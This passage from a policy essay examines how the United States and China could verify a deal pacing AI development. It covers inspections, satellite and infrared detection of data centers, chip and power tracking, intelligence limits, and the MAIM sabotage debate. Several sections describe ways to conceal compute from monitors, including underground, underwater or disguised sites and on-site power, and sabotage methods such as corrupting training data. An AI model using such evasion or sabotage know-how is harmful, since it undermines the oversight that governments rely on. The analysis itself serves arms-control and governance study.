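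Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left (Uppsala University, 2026). Checking a data center's declared work would need deeper access, because inspectors can recognise a missile-sized container at the gate but can't tell what a server is computing by looking at it.

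Washington and Beijing would not have to create an international agency first, because they could exchange inventories and inspectors themselves. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates the feasibility of mandatory hardware inventories as low at present because no central body exists to demand them. But in the agreements covered by Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, the parties did the inspecting themselves in 58 of 61 two-party verification arrangements.

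However, reading a company's code could expose its models and methods, which governments may come to guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart suggest neutral inspectors, or inspectors who live at the site and have little contact with home. But a single theft could reveal years of work, and a rival that expects the race to end soon would have a strong reason to attempt one.

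Limits on data flow avoid this problem because inspectors can check the cables without reading any code. The limits would allow groups of about 128 chips to exchange data freely but let very little pass between groups. Companies could still offer text services, though perhaps not images or video. The weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, such as DiLoCo, which reduced it 500-fold.

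Switching chips off protects every secret but leaves the chips unused. If H100s rent for $2 an hour each, idling a million of them would lose $48 million a day in rent, or about $17.5 billion a year. If the United States and China each switched off a tenth of their AI compute, the United States would idle about seven times as much as China.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) predicted that states would be less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because AI then ranked low among their security concerns. That reason is weaker now that AI has reached the top of summit agendas, but a government would still have to be very frightened to accept them. IFP warns that, without better verification technology, pacing could turn into a pause, because governments could not stop the dangerous work while letting the rest continue.

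Giving inspectors access can cut the engineering time from years to months, but governments may need longer to agree to it. It also works only at sites that inspectors know about. If the parties sign a deal before the technology is ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the work of checking that a rival complies.

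## National intelligence on large data centers as a stopgap

IFP urges American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and how they use it, in case a deal comes before verification technology is ready. The agencies already do similar work tracking nuclear material to help international inspectors. After the technology arrived, the agencies would still have to look for undeclared sites.

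Some American and Soviet arms treaties relied on intelligence alone. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that neither side inspected the other's weapons, and each counted them by satellite and presumably with the help of spies. Both countries mostly kept to the limits. The record on hidden facilities is worse. International inspectors whose job was to stop new countries from building nuclear weapons at first concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite the inspections.

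Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation, whereas AI chips are manufactured goods that emit mainly heat.

### What satellite photographs show

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and buying them does not require the rival's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what such images reveal about two sites: a data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. A trained imagery analyst compared dated pictures of each site with company announcements, permits and statements from the local utility.

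Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site, and an image from the day before is consistent with this. Earlier images show construction yards at the site in May 2024, five months before the company announced anything. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025, but that April it moved completion of an initial phase to December 2026.

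In Memphis, the analyst identified three electrical substations. The utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third looked about as large as the bigger one, so the analyst inferred that it would add another 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans. Epoch AI estimated the whole site's capacity by counting the cooling equipment. Its estimate was much rougher, about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

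Aerial photographs also revealed a violation by xAI, which had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines but had 35 on site. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

A monitor checking an AI deal would similarly compare what a party says about a building with what is there. But the locations of these two sites were already public. The Federation of American Scientists study warns that analysts may be unable to find even a very large data center from scratch, because the buildings can look generic. The picture of the 35 turbines was taken from a hired aeroplane, and China would not allow such a flight over a site it wanted to hide.

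Epoch AI has the same difficulty with its public catalogue of data centers. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers recognise AI sites by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, but when published images don't lead them to a site, they search for documents such as permits. A secret military project wouldn't have public permits. Even in the United States, Epoch AI expects to miss many sites below 100 megawatts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

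### Heat, electricity, chips and money

Ordinary photographs of a finished data center show little change, so they are poor evidence of whether it is running. Infrared images could help. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can resolve details as small as 3.5 meters, which is probably fine enough to show heat from individual buildings and cooling units. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because heat from so many chips is hard to mask. A builder could still put the site underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

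An extreme way to hide a data center is to put it underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined a submerged cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents and found that satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be much harder to hide, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and commercial ships carry trackers.

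Repairs are an even bigger problem, because nobody can reach into a sealed capsule on the seabed to reconnect a cable. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Teague and colleagues think a state that wants to cheat is more likely to choose an underground site or one disguised as a factory.

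An agency can also look for a data center's electricity use. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Economists have used Chinese energy figures to question the country's official growth figures, and an agency with access to grid records could similarly look for unexplained demand.

However, many other businesses run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten mention smelters, paper mills and chemical plants, along with 137 American cryptocurrency mines whose estimated capacity averages 75 megawatts. A state could also generate the power on site. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

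Chip records can show how many chips a country could be hiding, but not where they are. Epoch AI could not link 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of them. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a loose one, since it would fill more than 30 clusters of 30,000 chips. Customs records can reveal a suspicious surge of chip imports into one region, but they don't cover chips that a country makes for itself.

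Governments could also detect large data centers through payments, by requiring banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already do for suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Such reporting should work fairly well against a company buying chips through foreign banks, but it would tell a rival very little about a state that buys from its own factories through its own banks.

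### Intercepted messages and human sources

Intercepted messages can reveal what people intend to do with their equipment, while photographs and chip records measure only the equipment itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could direct their existing surveillance at AI developers, data centers and chip producers. It is hard to judge from public information how much the agencies would learn, and a careful project would keep its communications off outside networks.

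*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but fill the world with noise and disinformation. It concludes that human sources will become more important. They may also become harder to run, because counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where an intelligence officer will operate.

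Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, such as spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible, with a lead time of under a year. Wasil and colleagues recommend financial rewards, and cite the American program for reporting securities fraud, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers received $83 million in a 2016 case against Merrill Lynch. An engineer at a guarded military site would find it much harder to contact a foreign government, let alone collect a reward.

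The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 95% for a project with 300 informed staff and 26% for a project with 30. Automated AI research could therefore weaken this source of intelligence when it is most needed, because a project that automates most of its research has fewer people to recruit as informants.

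### Which clusters would stand out

Suppose one hidden cluster has 30,000 H100s and another has 800. Roughly 30,000 could train a 10²⁶-operation model in 100 days now. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, roughly 800 could train an equally capable model in the same time two years from now. Estimates of the power needed per chip, including its share of the power for other equipment, range from 1.0 kilowatts (Koopmanschap and Barten) through 1.3 (Scher and Thiergart) to 1.5 (Teague and colleagues).

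Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data center that cost $9 billion and has about 199,000 H100-equivalents, which gives an estimate of about $45,000 per H100-equivalent.

| | 30,000 H100s | 800 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 30 to 45 megawatts | 0.8 to 1.2 megawatts |
| Capital cost | $1.4 billion | $36 million |
| Visible cooling | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
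| Data centers in the same class | 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 megawatts | Up to 30,000 worldwide above 0.1 megawatts |

The larger cluster would probably stand out if nobody disguised it. Even 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and very few American commercial buildings that small have cooling towers. In a small test on sites that nobody was trying to hide, a program written by the researcher Joshua Clymer to sort satellite images recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The smaller cluster would look like part of an ordinary office or hospital, and its power use would be unremarkable.

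Newer chips will fit more computing power under the 10-megawatt line. The Omaha site now uses 237 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 1.2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and use 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts for each. At that rate, 30,000 H100-equivalents would need only 13 megawatts, and a site just under the line could hold nearly 23,000. Better algorithms would also make each H100-equivalent more useful, so the projects that satellites miss will become more capable every year, even if satellite cameras stay as good as they are now.

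Deliberate concealment makes large data centers harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 with full confidence. Their judgment is based on public methods, and intelligence agencies may do better.

### Knowing what a site computes

Cooling towers, electricity and chip sales indicate how much computing a site could do, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run automated research. According to Epoch AI, even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show outsiders who uses it and how much, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from others. This problem is greater in China than in the United States, where companies often announce such contracts.

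A large data center usually takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build, and the construction is visible from space for much of that time. A state that broke a deal by building new sites would therefore probably give its rival many months of warning in which to respond. But a company that already has the chips can switch them from serving customers to AI research without changing anything on the outside of the building.

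To distinguish training from other work, power meters would have to be on site or close by and take readings many times a second. Grid records that a spy obtains are likely to be much coarser. Intercepted messages and human sources would then be the main evidence of what a rival's chips are doing, and they are the least dependable kinds of intelligence. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of national intelligence as "unclear" and treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

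Intelligence agencies that monitor hardware can also miss progress that comes from better ideas. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms, so a count of China's largest data centers would not have predicted the model.

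Intelligence is therefore much better suited to checking how much AI hardware a country has than how the country uses it, and IFP defines pacing as a limit on use.

### Misses and false alarms

An agency can fail by missing a real violation or by reporting one that isn't there. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. Such a mistake could wreck a deal that both sides were keeping, or provoke sabotage.

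False alarms outnumber real discoveries when hidden projects are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 large candidate sites is a secret AI data center, and analysts have a 90% chance of flagging it and a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. They would raise about 20 false alarms, and any given alarm would have only a 4% chance of being right. If the secret data center were one of 20,000 smaller sites, analysts with the same error rates would raise about 400 false alarms, and the chance that a given alarm is right would fall to about 0.2%.

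An intelligence agency could investigate 20 suspicious sites one by one with other methods, but 400 would overwhelm it. Inspectors could settle most of these cases with a visit, but a deal based on intelligence doesn't include inspections.

There are few good estimates of the chance of catching a hidden project. The most ambitious attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the Plan A proposal mentioned earlier. The group modelled covert projects for *AI 2040*, its scenario of how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. In one branch, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's stock by 2029. *Additional Research for Plan A* describes the modelling as the group's current best guess and says that team members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

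International nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). The paper's model assumes a similar detection rate for secret enrichment plants, which looks optimistic given how many undeclared sites inspectors have missed. That rate would be even more optimistic for AI, which has no equivalent of radiation to detect and no inspectors.

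Combining sources should raise the chance of detecting a project. If photographs, grid records, chip records and human sources each have an independent 40% chance of revealing it within a year, together they have an 87% chance. But a site inside a mountain with its own power plant could evade both photographs and grid records. The remaining two sources would have a 64% chance.

How quickly an agency finds a hidden project matters as much as whether it eventually does. If it has a 10% chance of finding the project each month, it has a 72% chance of finding it within a year, but the average wait is ten months. In the earlier calculation about keeping a deal, two parties with a year left needed to detect a breach within six months, even when a breach could not win the race outright. An agency that wanted a 90% chance of finding a project within three months would need a 54% chance each month.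 Daley similarly says that if monitors discover a training run only after the developer has trained the model and copied it, they are too late to give a warning.

Intelligence agencies have better odds of detecting the projects that matter most on a short timeline. If turning automated research into superintelligence quickly takes hundreds of thousands of chips, a hidden attempt would need a very large site or many smaller ones, a lot of electricity and a noticeable share of the world's chips, which would give an agency several chances to notice it. An agency would probably miss a cluster of a few hundred chips, so a deal that depended on finding every such cluster would fail.

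### One country is easier to watch

Intelligence would probably give China a better view of American data centers than it would give the United States of Chinese ones. American companies announce their data centers and file for permits, utilities publish power plans, and journalists and residents look for discrepancies. China publishes less and puts fewer restrictions on its security services, and its leading AI companies have close ties to the government. According to AI Frontiers, Western AI companies are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* is equally pessimistic about security at American data centers.

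The United States has some advantages of its own. The companies that design and make most AI chips are American or based in allied countries, so the US government can obtain records of many of the chips that China buys. Chinese developers also publish many of their models, which lets outsiders test them directly. These advantages would help least against a secret project, which would probably begin with smuggled or Chinese-made chips and an unpublished model.

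China could probably verify American restraint more easily than the United States could verify Chinese restraint. A deal that relied on intelligence alone would therefore require the United States, already the more reluctant party, to take more on trust. China would also have less reason to accept inspectors later, since it would gain less from them than the United States would.

### Monitoring and theft

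A spy who can read a company's training logs to check whether it is keeping a deal can usually copy its methods too. The target can't tell which the spy intends, and the spy's government may want both. AI Frontiers notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying because it helped keep deterrence stable, though botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation. Counting missile silos by satellite during the Cold War did not help the other side build better missiles, but an AI company's secrets could help a rival catch up within weeks.

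Companies have good reason to respond with better security. This would make it harder for China to steal American models, but also to confirm that American companies were holding back. If Chinese companies did the same, the United States would lose much of its best evidence about how China uses its chips. Stronger security is probably still worth having, because theft could destroy a deal. But it may worsen intelligence on how chips are used during the years when governments would depend on it.

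Photographs avoid most of this problem. They show a site's size and power supply without exposing anyone's methods, and a government can publish a commercial image to support an accusation without revealing a secret source. It can rarely do that with an intercepted message or a spy's report.

### What the 1963 test ban left out

Negotiators faced a similar choice over nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so in early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space were much easier to detect from a distance.

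The treaty they signed that summer banned the tests they could detect and left out underground ones. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, ran Project Vela to improve detection and verify Soviet compliance. According to Baker, nobody has clearly established a violation of the test ban treaties.

The treaty was agreed quickly because it covered only tests that each side could detect, but this narrow scope also limited its effect on the arms race. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public in many countries, but the two superpowers kept testing underground for decades and developing new warheads. Later treaties between them banned underground explosions above a certain size.

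The first American and Soviet limits on missiles, agreed in 1972, followed the same principle. They covered missile launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could count them. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides later added more.

For AI, a similar approach would mean choosing limits that intelligence can check and accepting that other work will continue.

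| Possible limit | What an agency must see | How well it could check |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centers above 100 megawatts | Construction, substations, cooling | Well, unless builders hide the site |
| No new advanced chip factories | Very large plants and specialised machines | Well for now |
| Named large sites stay switched off | Heat and power use | Fairly well, if infrared images are good enough |
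| A cap on each country's total AI chips | Production, imports and smuggling | Roughly |
| No training run above a set size | What chips are computing | Poorly |
| A limit on automated AI research | What the AI systems are working on | Very poorly |

The limit on chip factories has the best prospects. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, because the process is too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Such a limit would also reduce the compute overhang. China could be hard to persuade, because it has far fewer chips and wants its own factories.

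The table also shows that existing chips could already support hundreds of frontier training runs. Companies could therefore continue automated research at full speed without building anything, and they would have even more reason to do so if they could no longer expand. A freeze on construction would then limit only the visible activity while automated research continued, as underground testing did after the 1963 treaty.

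Whether that trade is useful depends on how much a fast takeoff needs more chips. If a shortage of chips will hold back automated research, as Davidson suspects, a freeze on new sites and factories would slow the most dangerous projects quite a lot, but it would do little to prevent a takeoff if companies already have enough. Switching off named sites would reduce the number of chips already in use and is still fairly easy to check from outside, but it requires a far greater sacrifice.

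Daley considers a deal less demanding than a cap, in which each side declares large training runs in advance so that neither has to fear a surprise. He thinks this is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to last. Declarations would give analysts specific statements to check against other evidence, but an agency working alone would still struggle to find an undeclared run.

### Promises not to interfere

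Each side can make the other's monitoring easier without admitting inspectors. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's national technical means, chiefly satellites, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. The treaty did not require either country to change its existing construction practices, so an ordinary roof was not a violation.

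The START treaty of 1991 went further by having each side broadcast data from missile test flights unencrypted, so that the other could record and understand it. The two sides also agreed to roll some mobile missile launchers into the open at the other's request, so that satellites could count them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that similar commitments could make remote sensing of AI sites more effective by preventing interference and giving analysts data to compare with their images.

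An AI version could forbid both sides from blinding satellites, building large data centers underground, covering cooling equipment to hide it, or disguising a site's power supply. It could also require each side to disclose the location of every site above 10 megawatts. Such a list would have a precedent, since Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Officials might object that an attacker could use the list to choose targets, though a rival has probably already found most of the largest sites by satellite.

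These promises would protect satellites much better than they would protect spies. The 1972 promise covered only monitoring consistent with international law, and no government is likely to promise not to arrest foreign agents or repel hackers. The promises would therefore mainly protect the sources that show where data centers are, and would do very little to protect those that show what the data centers compute.

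A ban on concealment and a list of declared sites would make some violations easier to prove. A disguised data center would itself be a breach, and a photograph may be enough to prove it. Without the ban, an agency that finds one has to show that the chips inside are doing forbidden work, which it can rarely do from outside.

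## Whether a standoff can stay stable without maturing into verification

Intelligence agencies can find a large AI project, and in a standoff the threat of sabotage stops it. MAIM is the best-developed proposal for relying on that threat. Hendrycks and colleagues, who support MAIM, wrote that the standoff is not meant to last for decades. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) hope it can hold off dangerous projects "for some years". Deterrence would start with spying and sabotage, which each state can do alone, and then "mature into a system of international verification".

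The first stage needs no treaty. A state that sees a rival bidding for dominance could begin quietly, for example by corrupting training data so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly hack the data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Rivals who know this order in advance are less likely to mistake a small attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also sketch how the standoff might end, with AI making everyone richer, relations improving, and states letting automated AI research go ahead slowly under joint supervision and an agreed split of the benefits.

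### If verification never comes

MAIM's supporters expect verification because sabotage threatens every large data center, including those that only serve customers. A state can make a mistaken attack less likely by letting its rival check what a site is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments won't rush to build verification without a strong reason, and that a standoff would give them one.

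In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that this is circular. A state can credibly threaten to sabotage dangerous research only if it can tell when the research is happening. If it needs inspections to tell, it cannot use the threat to obtain them. It could threaten something easier to identify, such as ordinary data centers or power stations, but states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

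Without inspections, intelligence agencies can see the size and location of many sites, but not everything that happens inside them. A state could threaten to disable the largest sites unless it is allowed to inspect them. But the threat also gives the target a reason to hide, because an inspector who learns how a site gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it. A standoff could therefore lead to more secrecy instead of verification.

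Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that whether a standoff can last for years or decades depends largely on verification. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Without verification, each side is under pressure to break out first, in case the other is already doing so in secret.

A standoff might also become stable with little restraint. In war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he concedes the sample is small.

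### Whether a rival can react in time

A threat of sabotage works only if there is time to carry it out. The threatening state has to notice that its rival has crossed a red line, decide what to do, and disrupt the project, all before disruption stops helping:

detection + decision + disruption < time from the red line to the point where disruption no longer helps

That point might come when the developer has copied its AI to many places, or when the AI is good enough to defend the project against attack.

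Suppose a rival needs two months to detect a takeoff, one month to decide what to do, and one month to disrupt the project. If takeoff lasts six months and disruption works at any point during it, the rival finishes with two months to spare. If takeoff lasts one month, the rival finishes three months after it ends. Even in a six-month takeoff, the rival would be a month late if the AI could protect the project from the halfway point.

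Detection also depends partly on luck. The last two columns of the table allow two months to decide on disruption and carry it out, and use the two monthly detection probabilities from the previous section.

| Months until disruption no longer helps | Result of a four-month reaction | Chance of detecting in time at 10% a month | At 54% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months late | None | None |
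| 3 | 1 month late | 10% | 54% |
| 6 | 2 months to spare | 34% | 96% |
| 24 | 20 months to spare | 90% | Over 99% |

Much therefore depends on how long takeoff lasts. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections say that fully automated AI research would need months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. They say Abecassis thinks it could take days to weeks, but he gives no figure in his essay and says only that some people find it plausible that the process would be too fast to identify and respond to. Davidson's argument about scarce chips supports the longer estimates. But in the table, the threat works for some takeoff lengths within "months to years" and fails for others, so it could fail even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right.

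Even a timely reaction may leave the rival far ahead. In an illustration by Hendrycks and colleagues, automation speeds up research tenfold, so a decade of progress takes a year. Stopping such a project after four months would leave its owner with the equivalent of forty months of progress at the old speed, a lead of more than three years, unless the attacker also destroyed or stole what the project had produced.

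States could react faster by preparing attacks in advance and giving officers standing orders to launch them. This might save a month or two, but officials also use the month spent deciding to check whether the alarm is real. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, mentions the possibility of sabotage plans that activate automatically. Under such plans, a false alarm could start a conflict before anyone had checked it.

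Drawing the red line earlier would be safer. MIRI recommends putting it at advanced chip-making or at the gathering of large amounts of compute, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits. A large data center takes at least 18 months to plan and build, so a state that treated the start of such a project as the red line would have about 19 months to react, even if takeoff then lasted only one month. On a short timeline, however, many of the necessary data centers already exist. The state would have to use threats to make its rival switch them off, which is harder than deterring it from building more.

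### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could strike first without suffering a devastating reply. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why the echo may mislead. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of launching the strike. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

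[ *I* + (1 − *π*)*D* ] / *π*

For example, suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. A prize of 122 is enough to justify a first strike with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, but a strike with a 10% chance requires a prize of 9,100. Forces that can survive an attack therefore strongly deter one. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser has no such forces. The winner dominates the loser completely if it controls its AI, and otherwise both suffer the disaster.

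Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM never relied on retaliation. A state sabotages a dangerous project before it is finished, so it doesn't need forces that can survive an attack. They also say the victim doesn't have to be able to identify the saboteur, since the risk of losing the project deters either way.

This is a fair answer to the formula, but it makes time much more important. A nuclear power that can strike back after an attack has time to check whether an alarm is real, but a state that can act only beforehand loses its chance by waiting. Arnold describes how this could lead to a "preemptive spiral", in which each side expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so has a reason to attack first. A victim that can't identify the saboteur may also retaliate against the wrong country.

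### Whether the rivals would see enough, and agree on what they saw

Arnold objects more broadly that a state could watch chips and data centers closely and still misjudge its rival, as the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 suggests. Progress may come in bursts and at many laboratories at once. A state that feared sabotage might also spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it is. This would be rational for that state, but it would make the standoff less stable.

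Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this, but say these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Rivals that have discussed their red lines should make fewer mistakes than rivals that haven't. That is a good reply to someone who thinks dropping MAIM would remove the danger. But it doesn't help show that a standoff can last, because sabotage by mistake would end the standoff whatever the cause.

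Red lines are also hard to define. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI adds that developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do. A model trained to write better software may also become better at AI research, and new tools can add to its abilities long after training.

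Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM has a red line: a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no human help. They add that lines need not be exact. Courts enforce laws that require "reasonable" behaviour. Delaney notes that Russia is more careful near NATO airspace than it would be if it knew its jets would not be shot down, although nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down. If talking fails, a state can use a minor act of sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far.

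Vague lines can probably make a cautious government stay well back from them. They work less well when companies move closer every month for ordinary business reasons. By Cotra's estimate, AI has already increased Anthropic's research labour about tenfold, and full automation may differ from this only in degree. A Chinese official who wanted to object would struggle to say which of this year's steps was unacceptable, and an American company that wanted to avoid provoking China wouldn't know where to stop.

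### Whether they would think it worth acting

A government will risk a conflict only if it expects a rival's AI to put it at the rival's mercy. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons why it might not. When they wrote in April 2025, China was only about six months behind, and it could probably steal the leading models. Nuclear forces might survive anything an early superintelligence could do to them. Nobody has seen such an advantage before, so leaders may not recognise one in time.

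In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a lead of a few months can become decisive once AI does the research, because progress would be so much faster. They also think the security services would probably notice this, since spying on rival AI projects and preparing to disrupt them is ordinary work that requires no theory of superintelligence. Attacks on data centers may seem unthinkable today, but that could change, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

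Governments have given little public sign of thinking this way. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, judges in an undated essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden and decisive change. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest in which the use of AI counts as much as the quality of the best model. Since then the two countries' leaders have discussed the dangers of superintelligence, but neither has publicly threatened to sabotage anything.

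American nuclear policy further complicates the threat of sabotage. Generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja take this as evidence that a vague threat can deter, since no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney see the same policy as a reason for China not to hack an American AI project. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, because if the American threat protects the grid, it may also protect data centers, and China's threat of sabotage would then be much weaker.

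In his later essay, Delaney assigns probabilities to this scenario, with the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI badly enough to cause at least six months' delay, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI by six months or more. The figures are one person's judgment, though he has examined both sides of the debate. By his estimates, a standoff is a real possibility but not the most likely outcome.

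Delaney's first step also fits awkwardly with the timing condition. A very fast takeoff would give the leader an overwhelming advantage but leave the rival no time to react. If takeoff were very slow, the rival would have plenty of time but could also keep up, so it would have little reason to attack. A standoff suits takeoffs of intermediate length, perhaps from six months to a few years.

### Whether sabotage costs enough to deter

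*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises the simpler objection that a state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it has little reason to obey.

Let *G* be what a state gains by completing its project, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *E* whatever sabotage costs beyond the loss of the project. Racing on is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qE*, compared with nothing for stopping, so the threat deters only if

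*q* > *G* / (*G* + *E*)

If *E* is zero, sabotage must be certain to succeed. If *E* is a quarter of *G*, its chance of success must be above 80%, and if *E* equals *G*, above 50%.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that the threat can target a method instead of a whole project. A country that gave up fully automated AI research could keep the rest of its AI industry, while one that persisted could lose much more. In the formula, this makes *G* smaller and *E* larger. They also say the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This second argument may well be true, but in making it they give up the idea that the threat stops the race.

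A physical attack costs a developer more than stopping does, because a developer that stops can still use its chips to serve customers. An attack on a data center like Google's in Omaha could destroy about $9 billion of equipment and buildings, which is a lot for a company but very little compared with the value of world domination. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include wider punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would deter better but make war more likely.

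MIRI also doubts that *q* is high. Developers watch training closely, so they would probably notice interference, and they can restore a copy saved before it began. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached.

Frequent attacks won't stop a project if each one does little damage. Suppose superintelligence needs six months of undisturbed work, and a rival successfully attacks every four months, setting the project back two months each time. The project then takes eight months instead of six. It never finishes if each attack sets it back at least four months, the time until the next one. Cyberattacks may not do that much harm when developers keep good backups, but bombs and drones could.

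### The strikes on Gulf data centers

Until 2026, arguments about physical attacks on data centers were mostly theoretical. On March 1, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites. AWS said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires damaged some equipment. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

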